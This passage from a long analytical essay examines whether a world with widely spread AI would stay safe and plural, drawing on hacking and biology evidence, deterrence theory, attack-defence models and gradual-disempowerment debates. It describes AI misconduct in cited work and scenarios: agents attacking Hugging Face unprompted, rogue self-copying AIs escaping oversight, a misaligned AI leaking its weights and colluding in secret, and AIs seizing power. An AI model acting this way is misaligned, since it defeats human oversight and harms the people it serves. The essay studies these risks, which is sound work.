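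Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She would not be optimistic if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with political and economic turmoil. And because her proposal deals with people who misuse AI, she is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control.

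### Evidence from hacking

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders roughly four to seven months to prepare for new hacking abilities. That is plenty of time to patch a web browser that updates itself, but perhaps not a power station that runs on old equipment.

Attempts have also become cheap. At the British AI Security Institute's estimated prices, $1,000 would pay for about 840 long simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only about 12 with the closed model. The cheaper model would probably fail more often, but that may not matter to an attacker who needs only one success.

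The institute's tests show that many people now have access to capable hacking systems. Because the tests used simulated networks, they don't show what fraction of attacks would succeed against real organisations. To estimate that fraction, researchers would need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones, but victims have more reason to notice the successful ones.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an attack can happen without a malicious person behind it, so p has to include accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Independence also clearly fails in this case, because the hundreds of agents involved all came from one developer, OpenAI, and so shouldn't be counted as separate holders.

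A break-in at one company is still far from an attack that could end a civilisation. Hacking may be the area where a falling hazard is most plausible, because most victims can repair the damage and warn others. That would change if one attack could disable power, water and communications in many countries for months, because there might be nobody able to learn from it.

### Evidence from biology

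A randomised trial offers some evidence on how many people could use AI to make a dangerous germ. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. 77 participants could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

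AI did not help participants complete the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with the individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

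The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But it may also understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI and could not study between sessions, and the models were more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

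The trial is therefore modest evidence that, in mid-2025, AI had not turned large numbers of novices into capable virus-makers. It doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training. It measured the ability to do laboratory work, so it gives no estimate of how many people would attempt an attack or how many attacks would get past vaccines, air filters and quarantines.

### Whether the threat of revenge would help

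Defences reduce the fraction of attacks that succeed, while deterrence reduces the number attempted. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument that deterrence can keep peace among many armed powers. He argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. A state with such weapons may be unable to stop an attack, but it can punish the attacker so severely that attacking is not worthwhile. Deterrence doesn't require leaders to be wise or kind, so long as they care about what they could lose. Even a small arsenal can be enough, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying every warhead.

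In his reply, *More Will Be Worse*, Scott Sagan argues that organisations, not perfectly rational states, control nuclear weapons. Stable deterrence requires that no state attacks a rival still building its first weapons, that each side's forces can survive a first strike, and that nobody uses a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan thinks military organisations often fail to meet them because they follow rigid routines, protect their narrow interests and tend to favour striking early, and because many new nuclear states lack strong civilian control over them. He tests his theory mainly on the United States, where that control is strong, and reasons that any problems there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

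Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Surviving any constant hazard poses the same problem. The risk can also grow faster than the number of nuclear states. Two states form one pair of possible enemies, but ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of nuclear war in a given year, the total risk would rise from 0.1% to about 4.5%. Waltz would reply that nuclear weapons make each pair more cautious, and not every pair is hostile. But to keep the total risk the same, the risk per pair would have to fall to a forty-fifth of its original level.

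Waltz's argument supports a post-proliferation world less than it may seem to. He considered it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, and imagined a future with perhaps 18 nuclear states. He also believed that two great powers are more likely to keep the peace than several, because each knows exactly whom to watch. With several, he wrote, there are too many for anyone to see clearly what is happening, but too few for any to ignore what the others do. If millions of people or groups held AI, most could safely ignore one another only if no single holder could do enormous damage.

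Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Suppose an attacker values success at 10 and punishment at −100. The threat of punishment will deter the attacker if it expects at least a 10% chance of being caught. Waltz thought that even an anonymous nuclear attack would be too risky, because the state responsible could never be sure it would stay unidentified. He added that a state like Libya would have to be careful even if it did nothing, because the victim of someone else's attack might blame it and strike back.

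Both of these fears depend on having few suspects. If a victim picked one of ten nuclear states at random to punish, each would face a 10% chance of punishment. If ten million people could have launched the attack, random revenge would deter nobody, and deterrence would work only if the victim could identify the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a suggestion by Lindsay that, as attacks grow larger, the difficulty of staying anonymous may rise faster than the difficulty of identifying the attacker. If so, deterrence might work against the largest cyberattacks even while small ones went unpunished, though it would still fail against people who are willing to die.

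The Hugging Face attack fits Sagan's theory better than Waltz's. OpenAI is one of the most experienced AI developers, and its agents attacked another company without any order from a hostile leader. Software has no cities that an enemy could destroy, so a threat of punishment has to be directed at its owner. Making owners liable for whatever their AI does would give them a strong reason to supervise it, much as Waltz expected fear of retaliation to make states careful with their weapons. But courts cannot hold anyone liable for a copy whose owner they cannot find.

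### What would settle the matter

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would provide very little evidence about the risk. Someone who starts out thinking the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 55% confident that it is 0.1%. A decade without even a failed attempt would be more informative, but still compatible with a long-run average of about one attempt every three years.

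Measuring the three factors separately would give better evidence. Trials larger than Hong and colleagues', with current models and people who have some scientific training, could help show how many people can attack. Records of foiled plots could show how many try. If organisations reported failed cyberattacks as well as successful ones, researchers could see whether the fraction that succeeds is falling, and whether investigators find the people responsible.

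Researchers could also test the prediction of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If improving AI tools found fewer and fewer new flaws in software that defenders had already examined thoroughly, the defenders would probably be close to finding them all. If the tools kept finding serious flaws at the same rate, attackers might keep their advantage indefinitely. Researchers could also compare how long hospitals and power companies take to adapt to each new AI ability with how long that ability takes to spread.

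Nobody can safely run the same kind of test with a real pandemic. But researchers can measure how much air filters reduce ordinary infections in occupied buildings, and governments can run drills to see how quickly they would detect an unfamiliar germ and distribute protective equipment. If such measures cut transmission in crowded and poor cities nearly as much as Buterin hopes, the case for a plural future would be considerably stronger. If they worked only in wealthy districts, though, an attacker could still kill a large part of humanity.

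## Whether power would stay spread out

Even if a plural world survived every attempt to destroy it, one holder of power might still conquer the others. The value of the whole history would then depend mostly on the conqueror. If power stayed spread out for a century before one holder defeated the rest and set up an order that lasted ten thousand years, the plural period would be only about 1% of that history, and even a wonderful century would add little to the total value.

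At the start, the expected value of a world like this depends mainly on who is likely to conquer it. Suppose four in five holders would rule well enough to make the future worth 80 out of 100, while the fifth would make it worth 5. If all of them are equally likely to win, the expected value is 65. If each bad holder is four times as likely to win as each good one, because bad holders attack sooner and have fewer scruples, it falls to 42.5. If each is sixteen times as likely, it falls to 20.

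Herd expects the winner of a war between AI holders to be ruthless, but he sees a similar danger in central power. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he argues that the people who want power most, and fight for it most viciously, tend to get it. Fair elections can counteract this to some extent, but a democracy that controlled such an AI would have to fail only once for an emperor to take over, perhaps for ever. Letting chance decide which conqueror rules is clearly worse than a singleton with a decent ruler, but it may be no worse than a singleton whose ruler had to win a race for the position.

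### The race between attack and defence

The argument for safety in numbers, in which each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, works only if many AIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defence model, posted as a draft for comment, to estimate how likely that is. In the model, an attack is anything that permanently disempowers an AI that has not yet put up a defence.

1. The first AI needs a time T before it is free to act and able to attack or defend.
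2. Planning and carrying out an attack takes a further time A, so the first AI can strike at T + A.
3. The second AI starts after a lag L. It also needs the time T, and then a time D to put up a defence, so it is safe from L + T + D onwards.
4. The first AI wins if T + A is less than L + T + D. T is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves A < L + D.

One AI therefore prevails if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses, because it starts later.

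Nobody knows these times, so the two philosophers describe each one with a bell curve that has an average and a standard deviation. The first two rows of the table are their examples, with the numbers taken as days. The other two rows apply the same method to longer lags.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
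| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |
| 27 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 50% |
| 35 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 97% |

In the second row, the average attack takes 12 days too long. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4 days, so an attack succeeds only if it beats the average by about 2.75 standard deviations. Adding 20 days to the lag turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. The results are so extreme partly because the assumed spreads are narrow. If the standard deviation of the attack time in the second row were 10 days instead of 3, the chance of success would rise from 0.3% to about 13%.

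The simple version makes eight assumptions. There are only two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The leader can only attack, the other can only defend, and each acts as soon as it can. An attack always succeeds unless the defender has finished its defence, in which case it always fails. There is only one round, neither AI knows what the other has chosen, and they cannot bargain to avoid the conflict.

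T drops out because the simple model assumes that a finished defence always works. Bostrom thought the pace of development did matter. In his example, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach a crossover point and another three to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. If a defence can fail against a much stronger attacker, the rival may lose even though it finished its defence in time. The model leaves out this possibility, so it may understate the danger of a sudden acceleration.

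Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that an attack will probably take less time than a defence, at least until defenders have invested heavily, and less time than the lag. Either condition would be enough for the first AI to win. They show that someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. Their simple model therefore often predicts a single winner, the outcome they consider more dangerous.

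In the model, a multipolar world becomes more likely when there are more AIs and none of them knows whether it is ahead. An AI that might be behind has less to gain from attacking and more to lose from being caught without a defence. An attacker also has to divide its resources among more targets. If it has an independent 90% chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating all ten is about 35%, and its chance of defeating all hundred is about 0.003%. But if the hundred rivals are copies of one AI with the same flaw, a single method might work against all of them, and the chance could stay near 90%.

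### Leads that grow and rivals that unite

A leader may not need a sudden attack if its power grows fast enough. A head start matters more the faster power doubles. If two holders grow at the same rate and one is four months ahead, the leader is 1.26 times as strong when power doubles every year, 16 times as strong when it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times as strong when it doubles every week.

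Millidge tentatively doubts that the fastest kind of growth will happen. Training a new model takes about three to six months, so a leader four months ahead might complete only one round of self-improvement before its rivals reached its earlier level. Each further improvement also seems to take a larger increase in resources, and people cannot build chip factories and power stations in a few days. He accepts that AIs might improve much faster if they could learn new skills without retraining.

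He also argues that a leader strong enough to beat any single rival may still lose to several at once. If a leader has 30% of the world's power and seven others have 10% each, any four of the others could together outweigh it. But if the leader's power doubles every year and everyone else's doubles every two years, the leader will be stronger than all seven combined after about two and a half years, so the coalition has to act before then.

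Millidge bases this partly on strategy games like *Civilization*, in which large empires grow faster than small ones. A human player usually overwhelms the computer-controlled empires, but when all the players are human, they unite against whoever is strongest. He thinks rivalry between coalitions also became the main obstacle to world domination in real history, from about the 17th and 18th centuries. Before then, revolts and disloyal officials did more to hold empires back.

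Coalitions are harder to form in the real world than in games. Players can talk instantly and mostly want to win, but a real state may stay out of a damaging fight and hope others will do the work. The leader can also offer it a generous share to stay neutral. AIs might communicate as easily as players do, which would help a coalition. But an empire of AI copies could avoid the internal quarrels that weakened human empires, and Millidge expects it to benefit from its size for much longer than they did.

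Whether a coalition can restrain the leader also depends on the number of holders. Eight powers can count one another's forces and meet. Millions of small holders may have more combined strength than the leader and still never act together, unless governments or alliances organise them. A coalition is therefore a better safeguard for an oligopoly than for the patchwork in the 2025 sketch.

Coalitions can also keep power spread out without making life good. Millidge says the games tend to settle into two almost equal blocs that fight until the end. If real coalitions did the same, neither bloc would conquer the world, but people would live through a permanent war. He notes that there is more room for cooperation in the real world, where AIs could agree to share the resources of space in proportion to their strength.

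A leader could also win in space without conquering anyone on Earth. Millidge thinks distant settlements would be easy to defend once they were well established. An AI that blocked its rivals' spacecraft launches for long enough could claim nearly all the resources within reach. Its rivals might keep their territory and independence on Earth but have almost no influence over the long-run future.

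### What a hundred holders would do

In the comments under Herd's *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a reader imagined a world with about a hundred AIs. Most governments might have one, along with some companies and rich individuals, while ordinary people rented limited versions. Any of the hundred could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would stop it. The AIs would know one another's strength almost perfectly, so the weaker side in a dispute would give way without a fight. Ideally, no AI would have more than 20% of the total power.

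Herd wished a decentralised world could last but thought it would be too unstable to survive more than a few years. He expected everyone to want a smarter AI, both to do more good and to protect themselves. Even AI holders who had agreed not to build weapons would be wise to plan some, and probably to make a few. An attacker that could disguise its origin might also set two rivals against each other and wait. Herd thought a ban on weapons combined with a firm agreement to share the gains might work, though he did not know how governments could achieve this given present politics. He also suggested that some groups might flee to other stars, where distance would make building more attractive than fighting.

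The two sides differ on whether knowing more about rivals makes war less likely. The reader expected accurate knowledge to prevent wars, because nobody starts one they know they will lose. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, uncertainty about who is ahead prevents attacks, which they say is because their AIs cannot bargain. If rivals can rely on each other's promises, they can use accurate knowledge to agree on a settlement that gives each what it would have won by fighting. Otherwise, the strongest AI mainly learns that it is safe to attack.

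Another reader expected the hundred AIs to merge almost at once. War wastes resources, so some way of dividing them would always leave every side better off than fighting. The reader thought slightly better information technology would let the AIs inspect one another well enough to trust such a deal. The AIs could even change their own goals so that a single decision would bind them from then on.

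Herd objected that for some holders, eliminating a rival is better than any deal. A war might ruin a few decades, which matters little to someone who hopes to control the next billion years. He also doubted that AIs built from large neural networks could predict one another reliably by exchanging their code. The reader conceded that one party might dominate the merger, depending on the weapons available and how much the others cared about deaths in the near future.

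Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that bargaining would work. They borrow two explanations from the political scientist James Fearon for why rational parties sometimes fight. Each side may have secrets and a reason to lie about them, and neither may be able to make a credible promise not to attack later. A weaker AI has no reason to concede anything if the stronger one can accept the concession and then attack, so a merger needs something that can enforce it.

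AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines such an enforcer. Agent-4, a misaligned AI that its American developer has shut down, leaks its own weights, and more than a dozen countries start to use it. It works secretly with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. After an Iranian drone attack on a data centre brings the world close to war, the two contact Elara-3, an aligned American AI. The three AIs agree to divide space and design a fourth, Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the division.

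The peace in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is not a plural future as defined here, because an agreement that nobody can overrule binds everyone. One reader called Consensus-1 "the Earth-ruling superintelligence". But the result differs from conquest, because each party to the deal keeps a share to use by its own values.

The terms of the deal are less reassuring. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at about 10%, but they end up with 75% of space. Elara-3 accepts a quarter because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small share to the risk of losing everything. If real bargaining went this way, the parties least troubled by mass killing would get the best terms, and a negotiated peace could favour the ruthless in some of the same ways as a war. Kokotajlo, whose team published the scenario, found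 it a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar events often happened in the team's war games.

### Shared enemies and the threat of sabotage

Disorder could also lead governments to cooperate. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, describes a variant of the *AI 2027* scenario in which rogue AIs, which copy themselves and operate without human oversight, spread over the internet from mid-2026. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 of them. About 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare that states have started, 7% have various other aims, and 3% try to do harm. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres.

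In Ånestrand's scenario, states make the problem worse by using a stronger stolen or leased model for hacking. Copies of the model rent computers on their own, and a cloud provider extracts the weights and sells access to them. By April 2027 there are about a million rogue AIs, and other companies are only two months behind the leader. Constant crises, and then the escape of a much more dangerous AI, eventually force the United States and China to work together. The world settles into two "half-worlds" of equal political weight, which expand into the solar system under a treaty that superintelligent AIs oversee.

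In Barak's scenario, by contrast, a terrorist attack using AI leads the great powers into secrecy and an arms race. The difference may depend on whom governments blame. Rogue AIs that obey nobody are a common enemy, but a fifth of those in Ånestrand's scenario began as state weapons, and a government attacked by them could easily blame its rival. Even if cooperation succeeds, power ends up more concentrated than in the disorder that led to it, because two great powers balance each other and everyone else lives under their treaty.

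States that do not trust each other might still stop any one of them from dominating by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively seeks sole control of advanced AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They could use anything from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy.

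*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a ladder of escalation. States might begin with cyberattacks, then corrupt a rival's model, and finally destroy data centres or chip supplies. Ideally, the threat alone would deter states from provocative projects. The 1972 treaty against missile defences was similarly meant to preserve deterrence, since a state that could block its enemy's missiles would no longer have to fear retaliation.

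The threat works partly by making a failed bid for sole control worse for the government that attempts it, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recommend. A government might rate the present balance at 50 and sole control at 100. If failure would leave it at 50, any chance of success makes a bid worthwhile. If failure would leave it at 40, the chance must be above 17%. If failure would mean a devastating war, rated at −200, the chance must be above 83%. Sabotage also makes success less likely by delaying the leader while its rivals catch up.

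But sabotage works only if rivals can find and reach the target. A huge data centre is hard to hide, while a new method that achieves the same result with far fewer chips may leave little for them to see. Destroying a data centre also does not destroy a model if copies exist elsewhere. Governments may disagree about what counts as a bid for domination, and a government that mistakes an ordinary project for such a bid could start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

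The plan is meant for a few large states. Hendrycks and colleagues combine it with economic and military competition, and with nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. If the plan worked, it could keep the world multipolar, but it would do so by preventing the wider spread of AI that defines a post-proliferation world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that it might also keep AI less capable for everyone.

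### What the present gaps imply

The lag between closed and open-weight models in late 2026 is roughly three to nine months. If it were still four months when AIs became able to defeat one another, the holder of an open-weight model would be safe only if an attack took at least four months longer than a defence, which is a demanding condition. Closed developers may be much closer to one another. AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its scenario puts the second and third only a month behind the first. For those rivals to hold out, an attack would have to take only a month longer than a defence.

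These numbers suggest that a few leading developers could balance one another, while millions of people with older models could not resist any of those developers. The smaller holders might keep their AIs, but only because the leaders tolerated or protected them. No present model can attack in the sense that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean, so the calculation is more useful for identifying which gaps matter than for predicting what will happen.

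The evidence on computing power is mixed. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.5 suggest that followers can reach a given level of ability with much less computing power than pioneers. But after training, whoever has a thousand times as many chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Those copies can search for software flaws, design weapons and improve the next model. In AI Futures Project's scenario, countries with their own copies of Agent-4 still expect the United States to overtake them because it has many more chips.

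Policies that slow the spread of AI can have opposite effects on the balance of power. American restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms increase those firms' lag, which makes it easier for a leading American project to defeat everyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead prefer limits on the resources of every project. They also want automated tools that find and repair software flaws, to give defenders a head start. Millidge points out that strong defences would also make it harder for an aligned AI to disable misaligned rivals.

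Adding more AI projects is a riskier way to keep power spread out. It narrows the gaps between competitors, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having more projects also makes everyone less likely to refrain from building power-seeking AIs, and makes existing ones harder for people to detect and disable. Limiting every project's computing power avoids this problem but requires a worldwide inspectorate, which would itself concentrate power.

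## Whether people keep a share when AI systems compete

A decentralised world could avoid both catastrophe and conquest and still go badly for people. If AI systems do nearly all the work, ordinary commercial competition will largely determine who ends up with the land, energy and money. Alexander's argument is a reason to think that looking after people may be a handicap in that competition.

### A shrinking share of growing wealth

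In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that evolution will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. Natural selection needs only variation, traits that persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. Companies will supply all three by adapting AI systems to different tasks, copying the most successful and dropping the rest. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning they pursue their own ends with little regard for people. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better.

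At first, though, people do the selecting, and they can select for good behaviour as well as profit. Dogs are friendlier than wolves largely because people preferred to keep the friendly ones. Hendrycks replies that people will stop checking an AI's work after months without a mistake, and that AI systems will eventually develop their own successors. Millions of AI generations could then pass within a human lifetime. His argument is therefore much stronger if AI systems choose which AI systems to copy than if customers still choose.

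A group that grows slightly more slowly than its rivals can lose most of its share of wealth. Suppose two groups of AI systems start equally wealthy. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period. The other spends a tenth of its growth on people and so grows by 9%.

| Periods | Second group's share of all wealth | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | the same |
| 100 | 29% | about 5,500 times as much |
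| 200 | 14% | about 30 million times as much |
| 500 | 1% | about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as much |

The second group loses almost its entire share while becoming enormously richer. The same happens to the people it supports, because they receive about 1% of its wealth every period.

Whether this is a disaster depends on what people need. A growing economy can keep making more food, medicine and entertainment, so people's access to these depends on how much wealth they have rather than their share of the total. Their share does matter for buying land on Earth. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, the second group can buy only 57% as much land after 100 periods as it could at the start, and 2% as much after 500. Influence over the long-run future also depends on the share. No economy could really grow as much as the last row implies, and once total wealth stops growing, a group that keeps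 losing its share gets poorer in absolute terms.

People also have to be able to defend what they hold. If the second group could hold out against a rival up to 20 times as wealthy, it would be safe for about 328 periods, which is more than three centuries if a period is a year, but only 27 years if it is a month. If it could hold out against a rival 100 times as wealthy, it would be safe for about 504 periods. Better defences therefore keep the group safe for longer, but lasting safety requires laws that protect the weak however far they fall behind.

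### Production without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how such competition might end. Nobody in its main story sets out to harm anyone.

1. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another. They form a "production web" that can run without anything from companies outside it.
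3. Most of their workers lose their jobs, but they get generous retirement packages and everyone gets very cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone.
4. People eventually realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended, and people depend on them too much, for anyone to shut them down.
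5. The companies no longer need to please people. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If Critch is right, aligning or closing one company would achieve little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

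In Critch's fastest version, free software lets anyone set up automated trading organisations, which win people over with free houses and food. In the second year, three of them start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. They avoid war by dividing the planet into three sectors, but this cooperation among the AI systems does not help the people who live there. Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two countries rely on automatic retaliation and a false alarm kills everyone.

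One reader objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. Both would slow the process and give people more time to react, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more serious objection. A company whose AI serves its shareholders can automate as fully and produce as much as any other, so he saw no reason it would end up using its resources against them. An AI that understood the shareholders' interests would not sell the oxygen they need to breathe. This argument is good for anything the shareholders own outright, but weaker for air and water, which many companies could ruin together, as in Bostrom's example of global warming. It also doesn't apply to people who own no shares.

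### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain why governments and customers might fail to stop such a process. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because all three depend on human work and thought. People visibly steer these systems by voting and shopping, but this dependence is harder to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

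Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, most of which they earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century. If AI replaces workers, they lose that income. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement.

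Culture has needed people to carry it. Harmful ideologies have spread many times, but one that killed all its followers would have died with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on to one another would remove this limit.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and army might need its citizens even less.

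They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The growth example in the table shows how relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because the group becomes richer but still loses its ability to buy whatever is in fixed supply.

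Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to spread to the others, and they warn that some remedies will make this worse. If the state supports people who can no longer earn wages, they depend on it just when it no longer needs them. If the state also protects them from harmful AI culture, it gains power over what they read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

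### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the capital, so income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of AI systems. Governments could tax any income the AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He therefore expects power to collect in a few people's hands unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

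Suppose the average household has an income of 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital. A household with average wages but only a tenth of the average capital gets 64. Now suppose that AI makes the economy ten times as large and wages disappear. This household now gets 100, which is more than before, but its income has fallen from 64% of the average to 10%. A household with no capital gets nothing. But a 10% tax, shared out equally, would pay every household 100. In a rich enough economy, the owners could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves, so the difficulty is mostly political.

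Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state completely. One of the paper's defenders answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This seems right. A society that lives entirely on dividends and benefits has no wages to fall back on if those payments stop, even if its laws are no weaker than today's.

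Kulveit also doubted that formal authority would remain real. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. Another reader pointed out that Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, so the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

Part of this disagreement is about whom an aligned AI would serve. Davidson imagines AI serving particular people, who can correct it if it starts to push them aside. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, so that ministers would approve decisions they had no part in making. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Ordinary citizens would lose influence in both cases.

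They also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks that as long as people have most of the money, producers will have to supply what people like, and people will imitate those who are visibly doing well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people like, so whoever produces most of it can change demand. A third participant was more hopeful and suggested that material that favours people's interests could be about as engaging as its rivals with only 1% of the funding, because extra money soon stops making much difference.

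Davidson's argument is weakest for the kind of world that pluralists want. He expects leaders to cooperate because there are only a few powerful states and companies, and a few dozen people can agree. If AI spreads widely, there might be millions of parties, and none could protect human interests by holding back alone. Davidson finds the danger more convincing in a world with about 20 leading AI developers, hundreds of companies that adapt their models, and several rival blocs. In his sketch of that world, people who hand more control to slightly misaligned AI gain an advantage over their neighbours. They come to believe that it is fine for the AI to spend resources on its own pursuits, and they prefer AI that plays down the risks. Cautious people keep some wealth but become a shrinking minority. Spreading AI more widely may therefore reduce the risk that a few people take everything but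 increase the risk that people as a whole lose influence.

### Resistance and common rules

People might not accept this. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have often provoked opposition that changed how people used them. He expects political movements, counter-movements and differences between countries to produce outcomes that can't be predicted from any single trend. The worst disruption might even come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has built yet.

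This is a fair criticism of any forecast that runs in one direction. But opposition has to overcome the competition Critch describes. A country that limits automation is in the position of the group that grows by 9%. Its people may live well for a long time if faster-growing neighbours respect its borders. Davidson adds that AI could help people respond to a slow loss. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track warning signs such as labour's share of output, AI's share, and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make, though these measurements would be useful only if people could still act on them.

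A rule that applied to everyone would remove the handicap. If both groups in the growth example had to spend a tenth of their growth on people, both would grow by 9% and neither would lose ground. The rule could work for a long time even with imperfect enforcement. If 1% of all wealth escaped the rule and grew by 10% a period, it would take about 503 periods to catch up with the rest. But its share would keep growing, and others would have a reason to evade the rule too. Enforcing the rule everywhere might also require something close to a singleton.

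### AI delegates and markets for agents

Another hope is that AI could strengthen people's position in a world with no central planner. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives an optimistic account of how people could coordinate through AI agents that bargain on their behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by private agreement if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little.

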